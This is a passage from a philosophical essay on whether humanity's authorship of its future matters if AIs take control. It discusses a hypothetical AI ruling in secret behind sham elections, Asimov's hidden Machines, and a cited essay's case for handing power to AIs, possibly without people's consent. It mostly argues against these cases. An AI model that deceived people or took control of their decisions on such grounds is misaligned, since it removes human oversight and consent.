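The fine increased cooperation more when the students had voted it in than when the computer imposed it. The computer had overridden some votes at random, so the researchers could compare students who had voted the same way and ended up under the same rule. This comparison showed that the difference wasn't just due to groups that vote for fines having more cooperative people.

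This gives even someone who cares only about results a reason to let people vote. But the students were responding to what the screen told them about the vote, so a group would presumably have cooperated just as much if the experimenters had falsely told it that its vote had decided the matter. An AI that ruled in secret and held sham elections could therefore keep the benefit that Dal Bó and colleagues found, which it might lose by ruling openly. Someone who judges a ruler only by how well people cooperate would have to count that in favour of sham elections.

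### Handing over the future on purpose

A recent essay argues for something like the Machines, except that people would put them in charge knowingly. It even opens with the last exchange of Asimov's story, in which Byerley calls the situation horrible and Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research group Forethought, argues as follows:

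1. AIs could become more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and much faster at making decisions.
2. How good the distant future is may depend on difficult moral questions, such as whether adding a person whose life is barely worth living makes the world better. Getting one of them wrong could waste nearly everything.
3. A future that nobody deliberately aims at the good would have less than a tenth of the value of a sensible compromise between moral theories. That compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future.
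4. Almost everyone who ever lives will probably be a digital mind, and people might neglect or abuse such minds on an enormous scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that there could be a quadrillion times as many of them as there are humans.
5. So handing decisions to good AIs would greatly benefit billions of beings for every human who loses a say. Taking away one person's vote would be worth it to prevent a war that wiped out a continent, and here even more is at stake.

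Bentham's Bulldog says people should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, and should test them on smaller jobs, such as running a company. Humans could keep control of the solar system while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. The essay also points out that we already let representatives decide most things for us and don't let children vote.

The essay acknowledges that the fractions in the third step are guesses, but the argument doesn't depend on exact figures. If the human-run future has less than 1% of the value of the best one, human authorship would have to make it more than a hundred times better to match the best one. Hardly anybody who values authorship thinks it matters that much. In the laboratory, people gave up their right to decide for a gain of about 17%.

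But the argument compares an excellent future run by AIs with a poor one run by people, which is like comparing Ana's assisted profit with bankruptcy. We need to compare the AI-run future with an equally happy one that people brought about themselves. And anyone who says that the stakes *outweigh* the harm admits that there is a harm.

Those who think nothing can outweigh humanity's authorship of its future can argue that this authorship isn't anyone else's to trade, without claiming that it is enormously valuable. Suppose that while you are on holiday a neighbour sells your house for three times its value, gives you what it was worth and donates the rest to a hospital. The sale did a lot of good, and a higher price would have done more, but no price would have given him the right to sell your house. Likewise, an AI might have no right to take control of humanity's future, however much better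 it made that future.

Most people who believe in such rights also think those rights give way in a catastrophe, so the war example is a fair challenge to them. But the war would kill people who already exist and who could complain that nobody protected them. If humanity never fills a distant galaxy with happy digital minds, nobody exists to complain, so a defender of authorship can reasonably keep their position in that case. It is much harder to keep when people create digital minds and then mistreat them, because those minds would exist and suffer, and human control would not comfort them.

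The digital minds also have a claim to authorship. The essay suggests giving them political rights, after which they would outvote humans because there were so many of them. If they are people in every sense that matters, this would pass authorship from one group to a larger one, and denying them the vote would mean humans were ruling them.

It also matters that this handover would be public. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that people consent to, where they authorize a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from goals that somebody defines and enforces on their behalf. A population that debated the question for years and then voted to hand over power would have made at least one very large decision for itself, though its grandchildren wouldn't have made it.

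| Arrangement | Do people know about it? | Could they end it? | Does the AI adjust to what individuals do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov's Machines | They know that the Machines exist, but not how much they control | No | Yes, all the time |
| Silent intervention in emergencies | No | No | Only in emergencies |
| Stable rules, chosen in secret | No, but they can learn the rules | Only if the rules allow it | No |
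| Open handover | Yes | At first, and later if the AIs agree | It depends on what the AIs decide |

However, part of the case for handing power to AIs also supports doing it without asking people. Bentham's Bulldog expects that if AIs discovered surprising moral truths and told us about them, most people wouldn't believe them or wouldn't care. The same people might well vote against giving the AIs power. If the stakes are large enough to outweigh everyone's say in the future, they are presumably large enough to outweigh everyone's say in the handover too. The essay doesn't draw that conclusion, but weighing the stakes alone doesn't rule it out. Anyone who insists on a vote has to give people's consent a weight that doesn't shrink as the stakes grow.

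### Did people ever steer history?

All of this assumes that humanity has some authorship over its history to lose. The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that in an essay discussed by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Alexander thinks uncoordinated competition drives much of what happens, because whoever sacrifices other values for power tends to win, even if nobody wants the result. His remedy is a "Gardener over the entire universe" who would look after human values. Carlsmith is wary of this and says Alexander is prepared to risk a Stalin to get it. But if Alexander is right about competition, a gardener who answered to people might give them more say over history than they have ever had, though a secret gardener wouldn't, because nobody could give it instructions.

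Even where humans controlled events, very few people did. A peasant in 1300 had no more influence over the king's wars than he would have had over the Machines. If each person's own authorship is what matters, he loses nothing when a hidden AI replaces the king. So if humanity's authorship matters to someone like him, it must be for some reason other than his own share of control.

People may share in an achievement by belonging to the group that made it. A football supporter has never played for her club, but if she learns that somebody bribed the referees all season, the championship is worth less to her, and reasonably so, because she wanted *her team* to win it. People may feel the same way about humanity. Someone born after 1969 can be proud that people walked on the Moon, and might be sorry to hear that an AI had secretly corrected the landing. But this only applies to people who think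 of the group as theirs, and the subjects of an empire, for example, don't usually regard its conquests as something they did.

People may also matter together even if no one of them matters much alone. Suppose a town is on fire and ten thousand people pass buckets to put it out. No single bucket saves the town, but it would burn if nobody came. Now suppose a hidden AI would have sent rain if the buckets had failed. The people still put out the fire, but whether the town survived was no longer up to them, even as a group. Each person can lose her share in the group's control even if her own influence was never noticeable.

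A group can also create something without ever controlling how it develops. No one planned the English language, but its speakers made it through millions of jokes, mistakes and borrowings. Much of what people value in their history probably came about in this way. If an AI had secretly invented half of English slang and made it catch on, the language would be just as useful, but its speakers would have created less of it.

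Most people would lose little by losing this kind of authorship. An AI could set the direction of the world economy and still leave Ana to run her own shop. If it kept to stable rules, the shop would be more her own doing than it was when the system steered customers to her. The loss would be much larger for someone who campaigned for thirty years to change a law when the AI had already fixed the year the change would pass. In Asimov's story, such people join the Society for Humanity, and the Machines move them to other jobs.
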